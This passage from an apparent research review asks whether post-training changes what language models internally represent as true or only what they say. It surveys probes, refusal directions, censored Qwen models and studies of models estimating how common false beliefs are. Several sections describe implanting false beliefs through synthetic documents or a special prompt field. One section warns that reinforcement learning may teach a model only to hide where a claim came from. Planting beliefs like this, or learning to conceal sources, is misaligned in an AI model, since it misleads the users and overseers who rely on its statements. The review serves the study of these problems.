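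*M* = log [*P*("TRUE") / *P*("FALSE")].

If the model originally gave "TRUE" a probability of 10%, *M* was −2.2. If the swap raised the probability to 80%, *M* rose to 1.4, and the swapped place evidently carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every place and averaging over many pairs produced a map of where the model keeps such information. The influential places were at the subject, the object and the last word.

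The maps hardly changed with post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the base Llama's map and those of its later versions ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral's correlations were all above 0.96 except one, which was −0.08. In that case, the fine-tuned version called most false negated translations true even without patching, so the method had nothing to detect. The maps were coarse, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the scale to zero and rounded the rest. Two versions sometimes differed by half the scale at a single place, but the overall pattern is clear. It also held for facts taken from the fine-tuning data, so it was not simply due to testing facts that post-training had never touched.

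Two models can store a fact in the same place but in different forms, so Du and colleagues moved activations between the base model and its post-trained versions. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained versions, but activations from those versions often failed in the base model. Post-training had preserved the old representations and added new ones that the base model could not use.

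Truth directions also persisted after post-training. The researchers trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The table shows how accurately two probes classified statements as true or false using activations from the instruct version of Llama.

| Topic of the test statements | Probe from the instruct version | Probe from the base version |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
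| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

Except for Mistral, the two probes differed by at most 3.8 percentage points, and the largest differences favoured the probe from the base version. For Mistral, the largest difference was 4.7 points. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction changed the later versions' verdicts about as effectively as using their own truth directions.

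The results for refusal were different, which shows that the method can detect a change when there is one. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The instruct version of Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Post-training evidently created or heavily altered the direction used for refusing requests, but not the one used for judging simple statements.

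They also tried to explain why post-training changes a model's confidence in its predictions. Some units in the last layer, called entropy neurons, sharpen or flatten the probabilities without changing which word is most likely, much as the temperature setting does. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so something else must cause the change in confidence.

Training could move a particular claim from the false end of the truth direction to the true end even if the direction itself stays stable. Du and colleagues tested simple, uncontroversial statements, including false ones that few people have ever believed, such as "Cacti store water in their ears." They did not test popular misconceptions or figures for how many people hold them. Their results make it likely that ordinary post-training leaves a model's general machinery for facts intact, but they can't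 show where the brain myth lies along the truth direction before or after post-training.

### Knowledge that censorship left in place

Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects and publish the models' parameters, so researchers can study commercial models that post-training made less truthful. They can test whether the suppressed content survives inside the model. The same question arises when post-training corrects a misconception, although here the training suppresses truths. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 32 and 8 billion parameters.

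The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust the methods and 90 for the final test. To find out what a correct answer should contain, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model of similar ability. Each fact had to appear in at least three of that model's 20 answers and pass a check by a different model.

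The researchers then took ten answers to each question and counted a fact as known if the censored model stated it more often than contradicted it. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 26% of the facts by default and 73% with the most effective of several elicitation methods. None of the methods supplied information on the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the model. The best general methods also made much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, more truthful, but no method removed every falsehood.

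Post-training did not necessarily erase the remaining 27% of facts, because a small model may never have learned them. The 73% figure is also not an estimate for censored subjects in general. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the model sometimes answered correctly over those it always refused, which favours knowledge that survived.

Both models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented a model's answers as another model's work, it separated true from false almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking the smaller model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate worked badly, and it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Asking a model whether it answered falsely is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether it represents a claim as false.

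The censored models had presumably read plenty of accurate text about Tiananmen Square before their developers trained them to say something else. Their censorship shows that training can suppress an assertion without destroying the underlying knowledge, but not how much correct knowledge a model has about a popular misconception in the first place. Models encountered the brain myth in their original training text, alongside rebuttals, so they may not have learned the truth about it as firmly as the facts about Tiananmen Square.

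### Speaking in character

To see whether training has moved a particular claim along the truth axis, researchers have to choose the claim in advance and measure it before and after. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for role-play, with ten historical figures and five characters typical of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed and 120 others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

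The lightest ways of creating a character were a prompt describing it and a series of biographical questions and answers. Plain fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice was more thorough. The most thorough method was character training, which started from a written description of the character's voice and outlook, used DPO to make the model prefer answers that fitted it, and ended with fine-tuning on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

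They scaled the truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how much the training had raised the scores of the relevant falsehoods. They also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, the model had apparently just asserted the claim, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model had to answer a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

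| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character about 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs barely rose. When a user challenged the fine-tuned Darwin about the aether, it stayed in character and backed down, saying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. The same models stood by 64.9% of the true statements their characters would have accepted, so they did not back down on everything. Like prompting, training on biographical examples produced convincing characters with little change in the truth representation.

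Character training went further, making the model more likely to deny modern facts as well as to defend old errors. Its rate of denial was 37.5 percentage points above the original model's. A related measure of the shift in a deeper layer was +0.201, so the gap between character training and emergent misalignment may be smaller than the table suggests. Those two rows are also not strictly comparable, because the probe result for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while its behavioural results come from a wider mixture of subjects. The probe shifts followed the same order in a smaller Qwen model, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

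The models' behaviour matched the probe scores only loosely on individual claims. In the role-playing models, claims with a probe score one standard deviation above average survived the challenge about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for claims one standard deviation below. How readily a model defends a claim is some evidence of how it represents that claim, but no substitute for examining its internal representations.

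After plain fine-tuning, the old beliefs scored 0.43 on average, almost halfway between ordinary falsehoods and truths, and training had contributed only 0.05 of that. So falsehoods that many people once accepted probably had middling scores before fine-tuning, perhaps because they are plausible, because old books state them as facts, or because the probe partly tracks common belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to something other than truth on such statements. A false belief that 60% of people hold today could well have a similar score, whereas the claim that the Earth is flat would more likely score as plainly false.

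### Training on documents that assume a falsehood

The most effective known method for changing what a model represents as true is synthetic document fine-tuning, which imitates the way the model first learned its facts. A language model writes a detailed account of a world in which some false claim is true, then writes thousands of documents that could come from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and research papers. The developer trains the target model on these documents with the ordinary prediction loss. Researchers use the method to give models known false beliefs so that they can test safety techniques.

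In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how closely implanted beliefs resemble real knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims included invented recent events, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and flagrant errors (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts and editing particular parameters directly.

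The researchers measure the "belief depth" of an implanted claim in three ways. A deeply held claim should affect tasks that only indirectly concern it and survive scrutiny, and the model should represent it as it represents genuine knowledge. One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test its reach, the researchers had the model write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test its robustness, they either told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four rounds.

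Models that had only read a persuasive prompt used the false claims in their work but often dropped them under pressure. Direct editing seldom affected related tasks. Longer reasoning made little difference to claims implanted through documents, which mostly passed both kinds of test unless they were flagrantly false. One model, for example, used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

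An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained it. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested each probe on the remaining one. If the model represented implanted falsehoods exactly as it represented truths, no such probe could succeed. The probes succeeded for most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed for every invented event dated after the model's training data ended and for three of the five dated before then. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have used traces of the unusually many words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

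The ordinary probe also classified claims from persuasive prompts as true, which is hard to reconcile with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompting a character changes the truth representation very little. The content of the prompts is a more likely cause of this difference than the format in which each team presented statements to the model, since Sturgeon and colleagues obtained similar results with the other team's format. A prompt that argues at length for a claim gives the model reasons to treat it as true, while one that introduces Darwin only identifies the speaker. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of prompt on the same claims.

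These results suggest another reason the common misconception is the harder case. The claim that the Earth is flat resembles the flagrant falsehoods, which contradict so much else in the model that even 40,000 documents implant them poorly. The brain myth is more like a plausible technical error. If the original training text asserted it often enough, the model may have absorbed it much as these models absorbed their implanted claims, and may represent it as true. Post-training that changed only the answer would then produce a model that answers "no" while still representing the myth as true.

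Implanting a falsehood can also affect how a model represents unrelated facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an informal study of small Llama models, measured the gap between a probe's average output for plain truths and for plain falsehoods. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on documents about false claims reduced the gap from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogues left it unchanged, but training on a set of mathematical problems reduced it to 0.75. So false content may blur a model's general distinction between truth and falsehood, but training on a different subject can do so too. The test used only 40 statements, so the results are a reason for caution but not firm evidence.

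### False facts supplied in a prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in that field. Then they tested the model on claims it had never seen, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

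Before this training, the model often went along with the false claim but cited the prompt as its source. In one small test, it followed the claim in 30% of its answers, and in only 8% without citing the prompt. This is close to the distinction between using a sentence and asserting it, since a model that writes "according to the facts provided" has not asserted that those facts are true. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt.

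On simple questions in the main experiment, that rate rose from 9% for the untrained model to 65% after training on 100 false claims and 86% after 10,000. The new claims came from the same program that generated the training claims, and the rates were lower on false statements from two public collections. Flagrant falsehoods were again hard to implant, and the trained model backed down when repeatedly challenged more often than models trained on one claim each.

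The researchers used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model was processing an answer based on the claim. Before training, these words appeared much more strongly when the claim in the prompt was false. After training, they appeared no more strongly for false claims than for true ones. So training changed more than the model's willingness to repeat a claim. The model still distinguished real people and places from invented ones fairly well, and it scored about as well as before on general tests.

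The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, determined whether the model accepted the false claims only when they were in the prompt. It did so at the rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, but at two higher rates it began to assert the claims even when the prompt did not contain them.

In a final stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate further. But the reward was nearly the same as the measurement, so they warn that the model may have learned only not to mention the claim's source. Developers who reward a model for denying misconceptions have the same problem. They trained the model to assert misconceptions less often, so a drop in the assertion rate can't by itself show that anything else has changed.

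### Which training changes assertion alone

The same training method can change a model's internals to different degrees. Lee and colleagues found the old components intact after DPO, but character training, which also uses DPO, shifted the truth representation in Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on a character's answers hardly moved that representation, while fine-tuning on documents could move it a great deal.

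What the training examples have in common seems to matter more. Preference training against toxic text, fine-tuning on a character's answers and, as far as anyone can tell from outside, political censorship all teach a model what to say when someone addresses it in a certain way. It can learn this by choosing differently among things it already represents. The present evidence suggests that these kinds of training mainly change what the model asserts. Standard instruction tuning probably does the same, at least for simple facts. Synthetic documents instead present a claim as background knowledge in thousands of different settings, and a model predicts them best by treating the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' variety was an important reason implanted claims affected related tasks. Emergent misalignment fits this explanation less easily, because a narrow set of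 bad answers is enough to cause it. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that it gives the model a different outlook instead of selecting a character the model already contains.

Fine-tuning a model to answer "No, people use virtually all of their brains" gives it examples of the first kind. This should stop the model from asserting the myth without much damage to what it has learned about the people who believe it. The model may still represent the myth as true, and could then fail to deny it when asked about the subject indirectly. Training on thousands of documents might correct the representation, but if the documents describe a world in which everybody knows the myth is false, the model may well learn that nobody believes it. None of these experiments measured the model's estimates of a false belief's prevalence before and after training.

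## Whether the trained model can still report how common the belief is

If ordinary post-training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, a model that has stopped repeating the brain myth should still be able to say how many people believe it. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on opinion surveys, in which social scientists compare models' output with real survey results to see whether models can stand in for human respondents. Some researchers ask the model to answer as a member of the public would, which tests imitation. Others ask what percentage of the public would give each answer, which tests whether the model can report prevalence. Post-training affects these two abilities very differently.

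### Knowing the odds without sampling by them

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed the difference with a biased coin. They told a model the coin's probability of heads, *p*, and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model gave to "H" as its next token should have been *p*, but it was often far off, even though the prompt stated *p*. When the researchers instead asked the model to state the probabilities or write out a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer to *p*.

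Reading the probability of "H" as the model's estimate of the odds would lead to the wrong conclusion that the model did not know them. It would be the same mistake to read a trained model's 1% probability of saying "yes" to the brain myth as its estimate of how many people believe the myth. The model reports that estimate in the verbalised distribution, whereas the answer distribution shows what the model itself would say.

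Meister and colleagues then turned to surveys. They asked five models to predict how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country had answered questions about politics, social values and books they might read. They measured the error as the total variation distance,

½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who gave answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the model's figure. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no answers in common. On a yes-or-no question it is simply the gap between two percentages, so a prediction of 40% for a true figure of 60% has a distance of 0.2.

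| Prediction | Average distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic), written percentages | 0.226 |
| GPT-4, written percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, a string of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, probabilities of its next token | 0.550 |

These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's probabilities were further from human opinion than a guess that ignored the question, because they were concentrated on one or two answers. The percentages it wrote were less than half as far off as its probabilities. Part of the error in the 30 simulated answers comes from chance, since 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

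People also attempted the task on the American questions. Their guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. Meister and colleagues did not find GPT-4's smaller distance reassuring, because people are known to be poor judges of what other groups think.

### Answers too concentrated, percentages too flat

The two distributions often differ even in which answer is the most common. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, prompted three open models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model gave the highest probability was different from the one it gave the largest percentage. Neither distribution was clearly better at identifying the public's most common answer. The written percentages were closer to human opinion because their shape was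 more realistic.

The researchers compared the shapes of the answer distributions using entropy, rescaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means every answer is equally common. Across six models and three collections of survey questions, entropy averaged 0.75 for human opinion, 0.32 for the models' answers, and 0.85 for their written percentages, so the answers were much too concentrated and the percentages somewhat too flat.

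Flat percentages could mean that models overstate rare beliefs. If each of these averages described a single yes-or-no question, the minority would be about 21% in the human survey, 6% in the models' answers and 28% in their written percentages. If a model shrank the log-odds of every belief by the same factor that turns 21% into 28%, it would report a belief held by 2% of people as about 5%, more than double the true figure, but one held by 60% as about 57%.

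But an average entropy cannot show that this happens. Most survey questions have more than two answers, and a distribution also becomes flatter if the model evens out only the popular ones. If the true shares are 60%, 38% and 2%, a model that reports 49%, 49% and 2% is too flat overall but exactly right about the rare answer. Models can also leave rare answers out. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested model-written distributions of air travel destinations, considering about 300 airports. For departures from one of them, Llama-3.3-70B listed only 34 or 35 destinations, in effect giving every other airport a share of zero. Whether a model overstates or understates a 2% belief is therefore an open question, and the answer may depend on whether the prompt names the belief.

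Flat estimates can also score well by accident. Without any instruction about nationality, OLMo-3.1-32B wrote percentages that matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one of the 66 places, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents happened to be nearly evenly divided, so flat percentages were close to their actual answers.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the model's own answer probabilities with the percentages it reports, so that the percentages keep most of their shape but usually have the same most likely answer as the model's own probabilities. This makes sense for simulating survey respondents, where a disagreement between the two is a fault, but it would be a mistake for false beliefs. A model that denies the brain myth and reports that 60% of people believe it should have a different most likely answer in each distribution. An equal mixture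 of its 1% chance of saying "yes" and its reported 60% would give 30.5%, which matches neither the model's own view nor its estimate of the public's.

### What post-training takes away

Post-training makes models worse at producing the range of answers that people give. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Across successive generations of Qwen, the base models improved, but the gap between them and their post-trained versions widened.

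Part of the problem is that simulated answers lose variety. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), they covered a narrower range than human answers and used fewer of the available options. On 28 outcomes from one collection of studies, every simulated participant gave the same answer. Not every model follows this pattern. On ten questions about family and health, *SocioBench* (2025) found that most of the models it compared exaggerated the public's leanings, while Qwen3-32B tended to even them out. Asking a model to reason first does not reliably help. According to *Beyond Averages* (2026), written reasoning seems to commit the model to a single justification, which narrows its answers further.

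For false beliefs, a more serious problem is that models often show more knowledge than the people they simulate would have. Aher and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models playing human participants often gave unnaturally accurate answers, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025). Zhang and colleagues repeated nine published experiments on business decisions with post-trained models in place of people. The models often reproduced the biases the experiments were designed to detect, but did not reproduce the spread of human responses, including the unusual ones at the extremes.

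Researchers in education have the same difficulty when they want a model to play a struggling student. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class sitting an exam and calculated how hard each question was for them. For 32.2% of the questions in the hardest third for people in one subject, more than 90% of the models gave the right answer. Telling the models to act as weaker students did not make them reproduce real students' misconceptions, a failure the study calls the "curse of knowledge". *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which models worse at mathematics imitated real students' results better than stronger models did.

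A survey of simulated Americans would therefore probably find too few believers in the brain myth. The model would have failed to imitate people accurately, but it might still be able to report the real figure. The study of 21 models offers slight evidence that these abilities are separate. The models could not reproduce the pattern of students' errors, but when asked to rate the questions' difficulty, they could judge to some extent which ones students would find hard. These ratings were a better guide to difficulty than the models' own errors.

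### Imitating believers and counting them

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities most clearly. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions, using 59 four-choice questions from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans' views on the economy.

The test of imitation had each model answer every question 100 times in its own words. The base models continued an interview transcript, and the post-trained models were told to play a survey participant. Another language model then matched each reply to one of the four answers. The test of reported prevalence had each model write out the percentage of people who chose each answer. The table gives the average distance from the real survey for the public as a whole. Guessing equal shares for the four answers would score 0.251.

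| Model | Imitation: base | Imitation: post-trained | Percentages: base | Percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.447 | 0.194 | 0.193 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.236 | 0.290 | 0.235 | 0.175 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.206 | 0.170 |

Post-training made imitation worse in every pair, even though the researchers raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. It left the written percentages about as accurate in one pair and improved them in the other two. When the researchers also asked about particular groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, post-training made the smaller Olmo model's percentages slightly worse (0.285 against 0.278, averaged over all conditions) but still improved those of the other two models. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model with no public base version, scored 0.130 for the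 public as a whole.

This is the best available evidence that a model can lose the ability to imitate people while still knowing how many of them hold each view. It fits the evidence that factual knowledge survives in post-trained models. Some of the improvement may come from a better understanding of the task, since the base models had to complete a half-written list of percentages while the post-trained models received explicit instructions. Even then, the knowledge would have survived.

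Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model one dominant character, the helpful assistant. In their view, the assistant draws on what the model knows when asked for a statistic, but when asked to be a Republican it becomes a character playing another character, which produces a caricature. In their tests, post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, whereas base models shrank them to about 70%. The researchers acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training makes output less varied.

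The loss of variety is partly reversible. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a post-trained 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give survey answers in the same proportions as people did. On questions not included in the training, the average distance from human opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that also counts how far apart the answers are on the scale. Doing the same for questions of fact would mean fine-tuning on the public's own answers, which could bring the brain myth back unless the model learned to answer this way only when asked to play a respondent.

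The main limitation of applying Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment to false beliefs is that it covered views about the economy, which are mostly matters of opinion. Developers had no particular reason to train the models not to give any of the four answers, whereas they do have a reason to train models not to assert the brain myth.

### How a model's own answer can affect its estimate

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the original 1977 experiments, in which 504 Stanford students made a choice and then estimated how many of their peers would choose the same. If models have a similar tendency, training a model to deny a myth could lower its estimate of how many people believe it, even if its knowledge of public opinion were intact.

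In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four of the 1977 stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. When the models chose freely, they nearly always picked the same option, so the researchers told each model which option it had chosen and then asked what share of the public would agree. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories. In one story, students choose whether to write a term paper alone or in a team. Claude 3 put the share who would work alone at 60% when told it had chosen to work alone, and at 40% when told it had chosen the team. GPT-4's estimate was about 60% in both cases.

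Claude 3 would produce exactly these figures if it always replied that 60% of people would agree with its choice, so they may reflect a stock answer rather than a judgement about students. The models were also playing characters, and the stories had no right answer. Still, a shift of that size would matter because it would lower a report of 60% for the brain myth to 40%, though the estimate for a belief held by 2% has little room to fall.

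A model's estimate may also be biased if it takes what people say as a guide to what they think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated groups in which 80% of the members privately opposed a policy but many went along with it in discussion. The dissenting members then estimated what share of the others privately opposed it. Their average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7.

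A model learning about public opinion from text has a similar problem, because how often a belief appears in the text can differ widely from how many people hold it. The analogy is imperfect, since the simulated members drew conclusions from a discussion in front of them, whereas a model may have memorized the results of a poll.

These biases concern estimates about a population. A model may also fail to acknowledge that the person it is talking to holds a false belief, but that is a separate problem.

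### Studies that include false beliefs

Very few studies have asked models to predict how many people hold beliefs that are false. The most relevant is *SimBench*, a collection of 20 sets of human data. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on it and scored each prediction by

*S* = 100 × (1 − distance of the model / distance of an equal-shares guess),

with the guess's distance averaged over each set of data. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than equal shares scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. On belief in conspiracies, however, even the best models often scored below 0.

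That result counts against the idea that a trained model can report how common a false belief is. Hu and colleagues suspect that training for good behaviour prevents models from representing such views, and they note similarly poor results on a test of manipulative attitudes. But models also did very badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, an ability developers have no obvious reason to suppress. The best models were also all post-trained, so we can't tell from their scores whether their base versions would have done better.

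Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on the whole collection. Post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points where people largely agreed and made them worse where people were divided. It began to make predictions worse at an entropy of about 0.8, on the same scale from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no question on which 2% of people hold the minority view has an entropy of 0.14, and one on which 60% say "yes" has an entropy of 0.97. If the pattern applied to false beliefs, post-training would make a model better at predicting how many people believe the Earth is flat and worse at predicting how many believe the brain myth.

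There is good reason to doubt that Hu and colleagues' result applies here, because they never asked the base models to report prevalence. They took the base models' predictions from next-token probabilities and the post-trained models' predictions from written percentages, using the method they considered most suitable for each. A base model that spreads its probabilities evenly, for whatever reason, will also do well on questions that divide people evenly. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked both kinds of model for percentages and found no general loss after post-training, although many of their questions divided the public.

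Several other studies have part of the necessary data. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) put 28 statements about autism to people and to three commercial models. People got 36.2% of them wrong, and the models got 44.8% wrong on average. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people believed psychological myths more than models did, and cites an earlier survey in which 829 people believed 43% of 50 myths. Both studies compare people's beliefs with the models' own answers. A further step would be to ask the same models how many people believe each myth.

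*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) uses claims closer to the flat-Earth claim, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals or that a copper bracelet can treat diabetes, but it is about simulating individuals who may fall for them, which is imitation. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) is about how much support the public *thinks* there is. A model could know that figure and still be wrong about the actual level of support.

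No published study appears to have tested models' estimates for a range of false beliefs held by fewer than 5% of people.

### Why small percentages are hard to test

The average distances in these studies are a poor measure of how accurately a model reports rare beliefs. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.2 is an error of 20 percentage points, so a model with that error could report a belief held by 2% of people as 22%. Reporting the same belief as 0% would give a distance of only 0.02. The questions are also unsuitable for testing rare beliefs, because researchers often choose ones on which people disagree. Meister and colleagues, for example, drew their questions on American politics from a set of 500 contentious ones.

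Counting simulated answers is a poor way to measure a small probability. An answer with a 2% probability will be missing from 55% of sets of 30 answers, and from 13% of sets of 100, the number used in Grief-Albert and colleagues' test of imitation. To measure a 2% rate with a margin of error of one percentage point, a researcher needs about 750 answers to a single question. Asking for a percentage avoids this problem if the prompt allows fractions of a percent, but Grief-Albert and colleagues' prompt for post-trained models required whole numbers.

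A better measure of error for small percentages is the difference in log-odds,

|log[*r*/(1 − *r*)] − log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]|,

where *r* is the reported prevalence and *p* the surveyed one. It depends on how many times too high or too low the reported odds are, so halving and doubling a rare belief count about equally.

| Surveyed | Reported | Error in percentage points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
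| 2% | 1% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 22% | 20 | 2.63 |
| 60% | 62% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 |

An answer of exactly 0% has an infinite error on this measure. Researchers can avoid that by asking the model how many people in 10,000 hold the belief and deciding in advance how to score an answer of zero.

Log-odds also magnify the errors in surveys themselves, and those errors are worst for rare beliefs. Some respondents click without reading the question, and others choose the absurd answer as a joke. If a share *c* of respondents are not answering seriously, and a fraction *g* of them choose the false claim, the survey will find

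observed share = (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *g*.

Suppose that 3% of respondents answer at random and half of them choose "the Earth is flat". If the true share of believers is 0.5%, the survey result will be 2%. If the true share for the brain myth is 60%, the same random answering would lower the result only to 59.7%. If all 3% were jokers who deliberately chose the flat Earth, the result would be 3.5%, seven times the true figure. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias.

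A model that reported 0.5% for the flat Earth might therefore be closer to the truth than the survey used to grade it. The two versions of YouGov's figure, 2% and 1.28%, differ by 0.45 in log-odds. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each person the same question twice in different words, or by including an invented claim that nobody could have believed before the survey. The share who say they have always believed the invented claim gives a rough measure of the noise.

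### The decisive test

A direct test would compare base models with their post-trained versions on false claims that anywhere from about 1% to 70% of people believe. For each claim, researchers would ask whether it is true, what percentage of people believe it, and how likely it is to be true. They would word each question several ways and ask the three questions in separate conversations, so that a denial in one could not influence the estimate in another. Base models would need a few worked examples in the prompt. Post-trained models should receive both these prompts and ordinary requests, to check whether a difference in format explains the result.

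The surveys would have to use the same wording and population as the question about prevalence. At least some should have results published after the models' training ended, because a model that can repeat the result of one famous poll may be unable to estimate how common other misconceptions are.

An essential control is a set of true claims that span the same range of popularity as the false ones. If post-training lowers a model's estimates of how many people believe the false claims but not the true ones, it has damaged the model's knowledge of how common false beliefs are in particular. If both sets of estimates fall together, the cause is more likely a general change in how the model handles percentages.

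The results could be summarised by fitting a line for each model:

log-odds of *r* = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *p*.

A model with no systematic error would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The invented values below show how different faults would affect the two running examples.

| Fault | *a* | *b* | Report for a 2% belief | Report for a 60% belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2% | 60% |
| Percentages too flat | 0 | 0.74 | 5% | 57% |
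| Believers understated throughout | −1 | 1 | 0.7% | 36% |
| Same low figure for every falsehood | −4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

The last model has learned only that few people believe false things, and a test would miss this fault if it covered only rare beliefs. Testing only common beliefs would barely detect percentages that vary too little from claim to claim. The range of prevalences in the test therefore matters as much as the number of claims.

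Post-training would succeed if the model rarely asserted false beliefs afterward and its estimates of how many people hold them became no less accurate. Only false claims that the base model often asserts can show this, because it already rarely asserted the others. Common misconceptions are therefore likely to provide most of the evidence.

To help explain any failure, researchers could also estimate each claim's corpus frequency and check whether the model was reporting how often people write the claim instead of how many believe it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier study that made a similar comparison, between models' written probabilities and corpus frequencies for lists such as state names and programming languages.

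No published study appears to have run the full test, although one may have been missed. Most of the materials are available. Olmo and Qwen have public base and post-trained versions, and Grief-Albert and colleagues have already compared them on both imitation and reported percentages. The main thing missing is a set of false claims with reliable survey figures, especially claims that few people believe, to replace the 59 questions about the economy.

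## How confident the model should say it is

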